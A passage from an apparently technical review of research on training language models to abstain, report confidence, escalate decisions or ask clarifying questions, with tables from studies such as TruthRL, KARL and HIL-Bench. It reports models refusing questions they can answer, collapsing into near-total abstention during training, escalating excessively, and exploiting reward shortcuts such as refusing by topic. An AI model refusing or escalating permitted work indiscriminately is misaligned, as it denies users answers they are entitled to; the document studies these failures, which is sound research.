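If a model fails most questions about minor poets, it can fit the labels by refusing every question about them, without using its internal confidence signal. Accuracy on similar test questions won't reveal this shortcut, because the same topics are hard there too.

The labels may encourage models to refuse questions they could answer. Zhu and colleagues found many pairs of questions with nearly identical internal representations but opposite labels, one to answer and the other to abstain, which they call static conflict. A model that can't tell two such questions apart has to treat them alike, even if it knows the answer to only one. Choosing training examples by the model's certainty as well as its correctness reduced these conflicts.

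Yang and colleagues argue that their models did not rely on a shortcut specific to the training set, because the refusals carried over to other questions. The multisample model declined 86% of questions about scientific papers published after its training data ended, but only 9% of questions chosen to be familiar. However, the two sets differ in subject as well as in whether the model knows the answers, so a model that had learned to refuse questions about scientific papers would produce similar results. Their test on ordinary search questions is more informative because it mixes known and unknown ones. On that test, prudence was 65%, but over-conservativeness rose to 24%.

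Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" partly because models trained with R-Tuning refused 87 to 99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts. Like the 99% refusal rate in Shi and colleagues' experiment, these results are weakened by the lack of a comparison with answerable questions of the same kind.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the labels teach something narrow. An and Xu used R-Tuning to train models on ParaRel, which asks fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, then tested them on ParaRel and TriviaQA. Their reliability score combines success at answering questions the original model got right with success at abstaining on those it got wrong. Llama 3 8B scored 79.0 on ParaRel and 49.5 on TriviaQA. The published scores imply that on TriviaQA the trained model declined roughly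 half the questions the original model had answered correctly. The topic shortcut could explain this, but so could the change in question format.

### Rewarding confidence in each answer

An and Xu's own method, FISCORE, doesn't fix the labels in advance. The model writes ten responses to a question, each with an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure". A separate language model groups the answers by meaning. A response earns a confidence reward of 1 in two cases:

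- at least five of the ten answers share its meaning, and it says "sure";
- fewer than five do, and it says "unsure".

Otherwise this reward is zero. A correct answer earns a separate reward, and so does following the required format. The model produces new responses as it learns, so the confidence target changes with it. Two answers to the same question can have different targets. If seven responses give W for tungsten and three give Tu, the seven should say "sure" and the three should say "unsure".

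The confidence reward depends on how consistent the model's answers are, so if all eight responses named Sydney as Australia's capital, each would earn it by saying "sure". The accuracy reward favours Canberra whenever the model produces it, but does not depend on whether the model says "sure" or "unsure", so it never directly penalises false certainty. When An and Xu removed the accuracy reward, the model abstained on almost everything. It could earn the confidence reward by giving different wrong answers and calling each one "unsure".

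An and Xu also compared FISCORE with a prompt that asks for confidence, and with reinforcement learning that uses one uncertainty label per question:

| Model and method | Reliability, ParaRel | Reliability, TriviaQA | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt | 69.3 | 55.0 | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, one label per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.3% |
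| Llama 3 8B, FISCORE | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt | 80.2 | 59.9 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one label per question | 79.0 | 72.0 | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FISCORE | 76.6 | 81.1 | 51.3% |

R-Tuning beat the prompt on the questions it trained on but did worse on TriviaQA. For Llama, supervised fine-tuning on the same one-label-per-question data scored only 47.7 on TriviaQA. Most of the advantage over supervised training therefore came from reinforcement learning, and the finer reward added about six points.

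The reliability score also relies on stale labels, because it classifies questions by what the original model knew. FISCORE raised Llama's accuracy on ParaRel from 48.8% to 59.4%, but the score gives no credit for correct answers to questions the original model got wrong. This may partly explain why FISCORE trails R-Tuning on ParaRel.

### Keeping abstention through later training

A model that has learned to abstain may lose the habit when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, asked Llama 3 8B whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, after its training data ended. The model said it had no information about this. After LoRA fine-tuning on an unrelated set of invented facts, it answered "Ringo Starr's". (Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis.)

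SEAT tries to prevent this in two ways. It freezes most of the model's weights, with the best results at 80%, which limits how far training can shift the model's behaviour in general. It also makes a copy of each training example with the subject's name replaced by a fictitious one, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently from the original model. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{new facts}} + \gamma L_{\text{change}},$$

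where the second term measures the change in the model's output probabilities on the altered examples and γ sets its weight. The model should learn the new fact about the named person without becoming readier to make up facts about strangers.

Shen and colleagues then gave the models questions they had no means of answering, and human judges decided whether each response properly admitted ignorance. For Llama 3 8B after training on the invented facts, the rates were:

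- **Ordinary fine-tuning, with or without LoRA:** 0%
- **R-Tuning:** 0.5%
- **Mixing in other unseen data during training:** 80.6%
- **SEAT:** 95.4%

Freezing weights alone gave 80.6%, and the altered names alone gave 63.0%. SEAT's models still recalled 99.1% of ordinary facts, so they weren't refusing everything. R-Tuning may still be able to teach abstention, because the task here was to memorise new facts while keeping a habit the model already had. Many of the test questions also contain clues such as the word "imaginary". The experiment is therefore better evidence that SEAT preserves refusals of unfamiliar material than that it preserves good judgement about hard but answerable questions.

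The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers. Teaching the knowledge refusals first preserved both, and the models still learned both kinds of refusal.

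## Teaching abstention by reward

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without anyone deciding beforehand which questions it should decline. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that always gives Sydney as Australia's capital gets −1 each time, whereas under FISCORE's confidence reward it would gain from being consistent.

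### Where the reward sets the threshold

TruthRL's reward is the payoff rule with λ = 1. The average reward for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right, so abstaining is better when p is below one half.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. If abstaining earns r, the model should answer when 2p − 1 is greater than r, so setting

$$r = 2t - 1$$

puts the threshold at any chosen t. A threshold of 80% needs an abstention reward of 0.6, and a threshold of 25% needs −0.5.

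Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three different abstention rewards on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and gave the model retrieved documents to consult:

| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

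The model abstained more as the reward rose. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cost 6.1 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 3.6 wrong ones. About 63% of the answers given up were therefore right, which is between the two thresholds, as the theory predicts. (These were separate training runs, so the comparison is approximate.)

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the score that this reward optimises. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, which corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold for answering, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 points per hundred questions and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6.

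### TruthRL against right-or-wrong grading

For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same models with a binary reward that gave −1 to abstentions as well as mistakes. These are the results on CRAG:

| Model | Binary: right | Binary: wrong | TruthRL: right | TruthRL: wrong | TruthRL: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 60.3% | 39.5% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
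| Llama 3.1 8B, without | 42.8% | 57.2% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 53.7% | 45.3% | 50.4% | 17.3% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without | 35.3% | 64.5% | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. In every row, TruthRL cut wrong answers by at least half and right answers by 3 to 10 per hundred questions. TruthRL's abstentions were clearly selective. With documents available, withholding 24% of the binary-trained Llama's answers at random would have left about 46% right and 30% wrong.

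The binary-trained model is a better baseline than the original because reinforcement learning also improved the answers. With documents, Llama got only 48.8% right before training. Comparing TruthRL with the original model would therefore combine the effect of better answers with the effect of better decisions about which answers to give.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a full point for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. On CRAG, this lowered right answers minus wrong ones from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suspect that the labels became outdated as the model learned, a problem that also affects supervised refusal training.

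### How a group of responses becomes a training signal

TruthRL uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. Each response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

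With groups of eight and the TruthRL reward, the advantages are:

| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrong, two abstentions | none | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Six right, two abstentions | +0.58 | none | −1.73 |
| One right, seven abstentions | +2.65 | none | −0.38 |
| Eight abstentions | none | none | 0 |

In the first group, the average reward is −0.75. An abstention is 0.75 above that average, and a mistake is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives the figures in the table. Under the binary reward, all eight responses would earn −1, so training would treat mistakes and abstentions the same way.

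When all eight responses in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. The reward then does not push the model back towards answering, even if it could answer correctly. One correct answer in the group would strongly reinforce answering, but a model that abstains 99.9% of the time produces an answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages in any group with only two kinds of outcome. If the penalty for a mistake were nine points instead of one, the advantages in the first group would still be −0.58 and +1.73.

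### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the TruthRL reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. With larger batches, accuracy also fell early in training, but less severely.

They call this the abstention trap and trace it to the mix of groups early in training. Most groups that contained both abstentions and answers had no correct answers. Every such group pushes the model towards abstaining, whatever the exact rewards, as long as a wrong answer earns less than an abstention.

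This explains why a model learns to decline questions it can't answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how it can also stop answering questions it can. They treat the decision as a gate: the model answers with probability a, which depends on an internal score v. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty, called the KL anchor, is supposed to prevent drastic changes in behaviour. For one question, the combined push on v is

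$$a(1-a)\left[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\right],$$

where v₀ is the original score and β is the strength of the anchor. The first part of the bracket is the expected score from answering, and the last part pulls v back towards its original value.

The effects of the reward and the anchor are both multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the fraction of the time the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The anchor therefore weakens along with the reward, just when the model has moved furthest from its original behaviour.

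If every question had its own gate, this would only slow learning. Che and colleagues prove that the model would then still learn to answer the right questions, provided the anchor is weak enough. But a network uses the same weights for all questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions can make the model less likely to answer the easy ones too. As the model abstains more, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

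To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on trivia and restricted its first output to either answering or refusing. They tracked its behavior on 500 separate questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97% right.

In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so a collapse can happen without that step.

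A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered, so the collapse is not always permanent. However, few developers would continue such a run for that long.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL did not teach its model to abstain on every question because answering may not have lost points on average in its training data. The test results fit this. When given documents, the original Llama got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, but on Natural Questions it got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. Still, a model does not always learn to abstain on every question when answering loses points on average. In the main comparison by Gao and colleagues, the TruthRL reward produced 54% abstention on Natural Questions.

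### Keeping the model answering

KARL bases the reward on whether any response in a group is right. If at least one is right, right answers earn +1, and mistakes and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and mistakes earn −1. KARL therefore keeps updating its estimate of what the model knows as training proceeds.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use KARL's reward, and the other half use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With this simpler reward, a group of responses containing only mistakes and abstentions doesn't train the model toward either, so the model can improve its answers before it learns to withhold many of them. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

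| Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 62% |
| KARL, no right-or-wrong questions | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 72% |

The right-or-wrong questions help, but they can't make up the whole first stage. When Gao and colleagues tried that, the model stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because it produced no abstentions for the algorithm to reward.

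Per hundred questions, a model trained with KARL gives 7.8 more right answers than one trained with the TruthRL reward, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, KARL scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. Part of the difference therefore comes from a lower threshold for answering.

KARL's reward favours guessing while the model still answers nearly everything. A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. In a group of eight, an abstention earns +1 only if the other seven responses are all wrong, so its average reward is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. Guessing has the higher average reward when p is above about 20%. This threshold rises as the model abstains more, because fewer groups then contain a right answer.

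Search agents may be even more likely to learn to abstain on almost every question, because saying "not enough information" is much easier than completing a long search. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. When abstaining earned just 0.05, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions, even though answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. An agent first trained on 5,000 searches by a stronger model did not fall into abstaining on almost everything, even when abstaining earned 0.8.

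Their method, AWA-RL, gives each question its own abstention reward, starting from

$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where p is the success rate of a model trained without an abstention reward. The "courage" factor γ controls how readily the agent should attempt an answer. Answering pays above 50% when γ is 1, but above about 25% when γ is 0.2.

A further adjustment lowers the abstention reward when a batch contains more abstentions than expected, down to −1 if the agent abstains on everything. This can prevent a collapse but can't reverse a complete one, because eight abstentions that each earn −1 have equal rewards and therefore zero advantage.

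Che and colleagues propose training a model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence estimates. A program later withholds low-confidence answers. The reward resembles RLCR's, but gives correctness more weight than calibration. Che and colleagues prove that with equal weights, as in RLCR, training could get stuck where the model gives only wrong answers and reports zero confidence in them.

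In the test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The experiment used a linear probe to read confidence from the model's activations and did not test confidence stated in words. The method avoids the trap by leaving the decision to the program, so the model never learns to make it.

### Letting the user set the threshold

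A fixed reward trains a model to use one confidence threshold for answering, but a doctor and a quiz player need different thresholds. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model for both. They drew a threshold t at random for each maths problem, stated it in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

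The reward didn't teach Qwen3 4B to adjust to the threshold t. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence c and let a program abstain when c was below a threshold t. To avoid choosing one threshold for training, they averaged the reward over every t from 0 to 1, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. The result is the RLCR reward: 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Rewarding calibrated confidence is therefore the same as rewarding good abstention decisions across all thresholds, provided something other than the model applies the threshold.

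*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) argues that the first attempt failed because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The prompts stated different thresholds, with different penalties for mistakes. But most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, and in those groups the advantages no longer reflected the penalties after the division.

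Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. In a group with six mistakes and two abstentions, the advantage of an abstention is then 0.08 at a 10% threshold, 0.75 at 50% and 6.75 at 90%, so questions with high thresholds could dominate training. To counter this, RLEC multiplies every reward by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. All the rewards at a given threshold shrink by the same factor, so the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining stays the same.

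He and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on maths problems and HotpotQA and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, the model again abstained at nearly the same rate at every threshold, which is good evidence that the division caused the earlier failure.

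The stated aim is for accuracy on answered questions to reach the threshold. This test is lenient at low thresholds, since a model that is always 68% accurate would pass at every threshold up to 60% without adjusting its behavior to the prompt. At the 90% threshold, the trained model reached only 81% accuracy.

Results on competition maths, which resembles half the training data, are more informative. As the threshold rose, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones, which hardly changed at low thresholds. The model also responded to threshold changes of one percentage point.

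### Fewer mistakes or just fewer answers

The systems used different questions and abstained at different rates, so their error reductions are hard to compare directly. Dividing the right answers lost by the wrong answers avoided can put them on a common scale. This ratio is the penalty λ above which the abstaining model scores better than a baseline that answers nearly everything. The last column shows the break-even penalty for withholding the baseline's answers at random.

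| System and test | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Break-even λ | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama on CRAG with documents | 60.3 → 56.6% | 39.5 → 19.4% | 24.0% | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| TruthRL reward, Llama on Natural Questions | 56.3 → 34.9% | 43.7 → 11.5% | 53.6% | 0.66 | 1.29 |
| KARL, Llama on Natural Questions | 56.3 → 42.7% | 43.7 → 16.7% | 40.6% | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| AWA-RL, Qwen search agent (γ = 0.2) | 55.2 → 52.9% | 43.6 → 27.9% | 19.2% | 0.15 | 1.27 |

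All four did much better than random withholding. A selective model withholds its worst answers first, so the more it abstains, the more right answers it tends to lose for each mistake it avoids. These results therefore don't show that AWA-RL is the best method.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, show that fewer mistakes can come from abstention that isn't selective. They varied the abstention reward on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one:

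| Qwen3 4B | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Original model, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
| Trained, abstention reward 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| Trained, abstention reward 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |

With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the trained model made fewer mistakes than the original model did when it had to answer. But its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same, so it did no better than if it had abstained at random. When the original model was allowed to abstain, it made about as many mistakes as the trained model and gave almost ten more right answers per hundred questions. With a reward of 0.3, the trained model did seem to abstain selectively. All these comparisons are imprecise because the test set had only about 100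 questions.

A smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, was very sensitive to the reward. It abstained on 7% of the medical questions at a reward of −0.25, 78% at 0 and 100% at 0.3.

Granite had the opposite problem on maths questions. The original model almost never said "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. The trained model got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model on data with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the maths questions and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Randomly withholding 39% of the answers from the model trained without the extra step would have done better, with about 40% right and 21% wrong.

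*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the TruthRL reward and strengthens its effect. After GRPO calculates the advantages, TIAR adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage, where p̂ is the share of the group's answers that are right. The advantage of an abstention among six wrong answers rises from +1.73 to +2.73, and that of an abstention among six right answers falls from −1.73 to −2.73. The adjustment is zero when half the answers are right, so the intended threshold for abstaining is still one half.

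Pan and colleagues report F1, which combines how many of the questions a model should abstain on it does abstain on with how many of its abstentions are justified. They do not report the number of wrong answers, so we can't tell how many right answers the model gives up for each mistake it avoids. TIAR had a higher F1 than the TruthRL reward on 17 of 31 datasets, but if each dataset were a coin toss, TIAR would win at least 17 about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 72.6% and 72.7%. With only one training run per method, these results are little evidence of an improvement.

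Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), gives a response 1 if it has no factual errors and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contains no factual errors, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. The reward alone doesn't stop the model from always abstaining, since abstaining always gets 1 and answering gets only p on average, where p is the probability that the answer has no factual errors.

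Group-relative training would weaken this incentive. If all the responses to a question are right, they earn the same reward, which produces no update. If some are wrong, right answers and abstentions are reinforced equally, so training mainly favors whichever the model already produces more often. A model that starts out answering well may therefore keep answering. A KL anchor would also help at first, but by Che and colleagues' analysis it would stop being effective if abstention took over.

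Accuracy on answered questions usually rises as a model answers fewer of them, so showing that one method chooses its abstentions better than another requires comparing them at the same abstention rate. On Natural Questions, training with the TruthRL reward gave 75% accuracy at 54% abstention, and KARL gave 72% at 41%. Because the abstention rates differ, these results don't show which method chooses its abstentions better.

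Among the search agents that first learned from the stronger model, one trained with a fixed abstention reward of 0.2 abstained on 23.9% of questions and was 64.9% accurate on the rest. Another, trained with AWA-RL (γ = 0.25), which tailors the reward to each question, abstained on 22.5% and was 66.4% accurate on the rest. Tailoring the reward therefore made little difference to selectivity once the agent could search well. It more clearly helps prevent collapse when training starts from scratch.

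He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR across a range of abstention rates, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A program applied the threshold to the RLCR model's stated confidence, whereas the RLEC model decided for itself whether to abstain. Their error rates were similar at equal abstention rates. RLEC's was slightly lower when all questions were pooled, and RLCR's was slightly lower when each benchmark counted equally. The RLEC model could also abstain more when the user asked for high reliability. Training the decision directly taught the model to apply the user's threshold itself, but didn't make it much better at identifying which answers to withhold.

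## Training models to ask for help or hand a task over

When a model abstains, the question goes unanswered, but a person or another system may get it right if the model hands it over. As in the Delegate Game, a model should hand over a question when the helper is more likely than the model to be right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives this as the best rule when help is free but fallible.

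A model may also need help when it has all the knowledge and skill a task requires, because the request itself can be unclear. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, a user might ask for a company's ten best customers without saying whether to rank them by revenue, profit or number of orders. The model may be able to produce each ranking correctly without knowing which one the user wants, so its confidence in its calculations doesn't indicate whether it should ask. In a long task, the model may also discover only partway through that something is missing.

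### A price for escalation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested models on a single decision with a simple cost structure. A model predicts a choice that a person made, then either acts on its prediction or escalates to a human. Escalating costs one unit of labour, and acting on a wrong prediction costs R units. By the payoff rule, a model whose prediction has probability p of being right should escalate when

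$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

The threshold is 75% when R = 4 and 90% when R = 10. Escalation never fails in this test, because the person's recorded choice counts as the right answer.

The models predicted real decisions from five datasets. Four cover whether guests kept hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers labeled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. The fifth, used as a side check, contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The six models tested on it escalated on 68 to 100% of these dilemmas.

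Most prompts include a hint from a simple statistical model, with its accuracy. For example, a hint may say that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers could therefore vary how likely a prediction was to be right and record how often each model escalated. They fitted a straight line to the results and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time:

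| Model | Implied threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

Every model escalated less as the accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. A threshold of 53% makes sense if a mistake is about twice as bad as escalating, and 92% if it is about twelve times as bad. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain. Size does not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious. The prompts didn't specify how bad a mistake or an escalation would be, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with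 another could end up with a very different escalation policy without intending to.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hints to infer how accurate each model believed itself to be. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without a hint and when told it is 85% accurate, they take its self-estimate to be 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

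This method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's confidence. But the model might also escalate more because the prompt contains less information, or escalate less because the prompt doesn't mention errors. The self-estimates are therefore less reliable than the implied thresholds.

### Teaching the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models adjust to how bad a wrong action is compared with escalating, by telling two of them it was four times as bad. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table shows how often the decisions matched the resulting threshold, which is to act only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

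| Prompt and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without costs are only a baseline, since a model can't apply a cost ratio it hasn't been given. When the prompt stated the costs, reasoning added 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. In RiskEval, even reasoning models ignored the penalty for a mistake, but models there had to estimate their own chance of being right. Here, the hint supplies an accuracy figure, and the model decides in a separate step after making its prediction. Models may therefore be better at weighing costs than at estimating their chance of being right.

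The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to get the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiply it by R and compare the result with 1. If the hint gives 91% accuracy and R = 10, the expected loss from acting is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, so the model should act. At R = 20 the expected loss is 1.8, so it should escalate.

After this training, the model made the right decision in 98 to 100% of cases. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had left out of the training data. They conclude that the policy generalises across domains, cost ratios and wordings. The film result clearly supports generalisation to a new domain, but the test used the same six cost ratios as training. Training also covered four ways of describing the costs, so the wordings in the test may not have been new either.

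Without the hint, the model wrote out the same calculation with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Any accuracy in that range leads to almost the same decisions, which are to act when the cost ratio R is 2 or 4 and escalate when it is 8 or more. The model therefore nearly always made the same decision at a given ratio, with little regard to which predictions were doubtful. It was still right about 84% of the time, because the right decision seldom depends on the exact accuracy when the ratio is very low or very high. At R = 4, where the exact accuracy often matters, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time.

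The training taught the model to use an estimate of its accuracy, but the estimate has to come from outside the model. This would suit a system in which a separate classifier provides the estimate. The training does not connect the model's internal confidence signal to its decisions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call the written reasoning critical, but they report no comparison with a model fine-tuned on the decisions alone. In the bandit games, Gemma 2 2B learned equally well from examples with and without the calculations. The prompting results, however, suggest that reasoning helps a model apply a stated cost. Written reasoning is also useful in practice because it revealed that the model was making up its accuracy.

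### Building tasks with something missing

In the escalation test, the prompt specifies when the model should decide. A coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, has to notice on its own that it needs to ask something. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026), tests this with 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software, and half from BIRD, where the task is to write a database query in SQL.

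Human annotators changed each task so that an agent couldn't finish it without learning three to five further facts, which the paper calls blockers. There are 1,131 in total, of three kinds:

- **Missing information (42%).** A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but nothing defines how short a quick one is.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A query should cover countries in the Middle East, and different users would include different countries.
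- **Contradictory information (22%).** A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

A blocker must have a single definite answer that the agent can't guess or find in its files, and learning one blocker's answer must not reveal another's. Trinh and colleagues also tested models on the tasks and kept a task only if the models passed it no more than 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied.

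The agent asks questions through a tool named ask_human, which uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than a person. The model compares the question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". A very broad question counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two blockers resolves only one. According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, the system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something itself.

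Most blockers become apparent only as the agent works. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers when it had the SQL question and the ask_human tool but couldn't inspect the database or the accompanying business rules, and 61% when it had full access.

### Scoring the questions

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two rates. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

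$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. The following agents all face a task with five blockers, and each relevant question resolves a different one:

| Questions asked | Relevant | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
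|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |

The first two agents have the same score, but only the second can complete the task, because the benchmark's tasks require every answer. Whether completing the task is worth five wasted questions depends on how busy the person answering them is. Ask-F1 keeps this trade-off constant and doesn't specify how much each question burdens the person, so it can't measure whether an agent would ask less when a person's time is more valuable.

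### How agents do without special training

Pass@3 measures task success as the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The table compares agents that received all the information at the start with agents that had to ask for it.

| Model | SQL, all information | SQL, must ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, all information | Software, must ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
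| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
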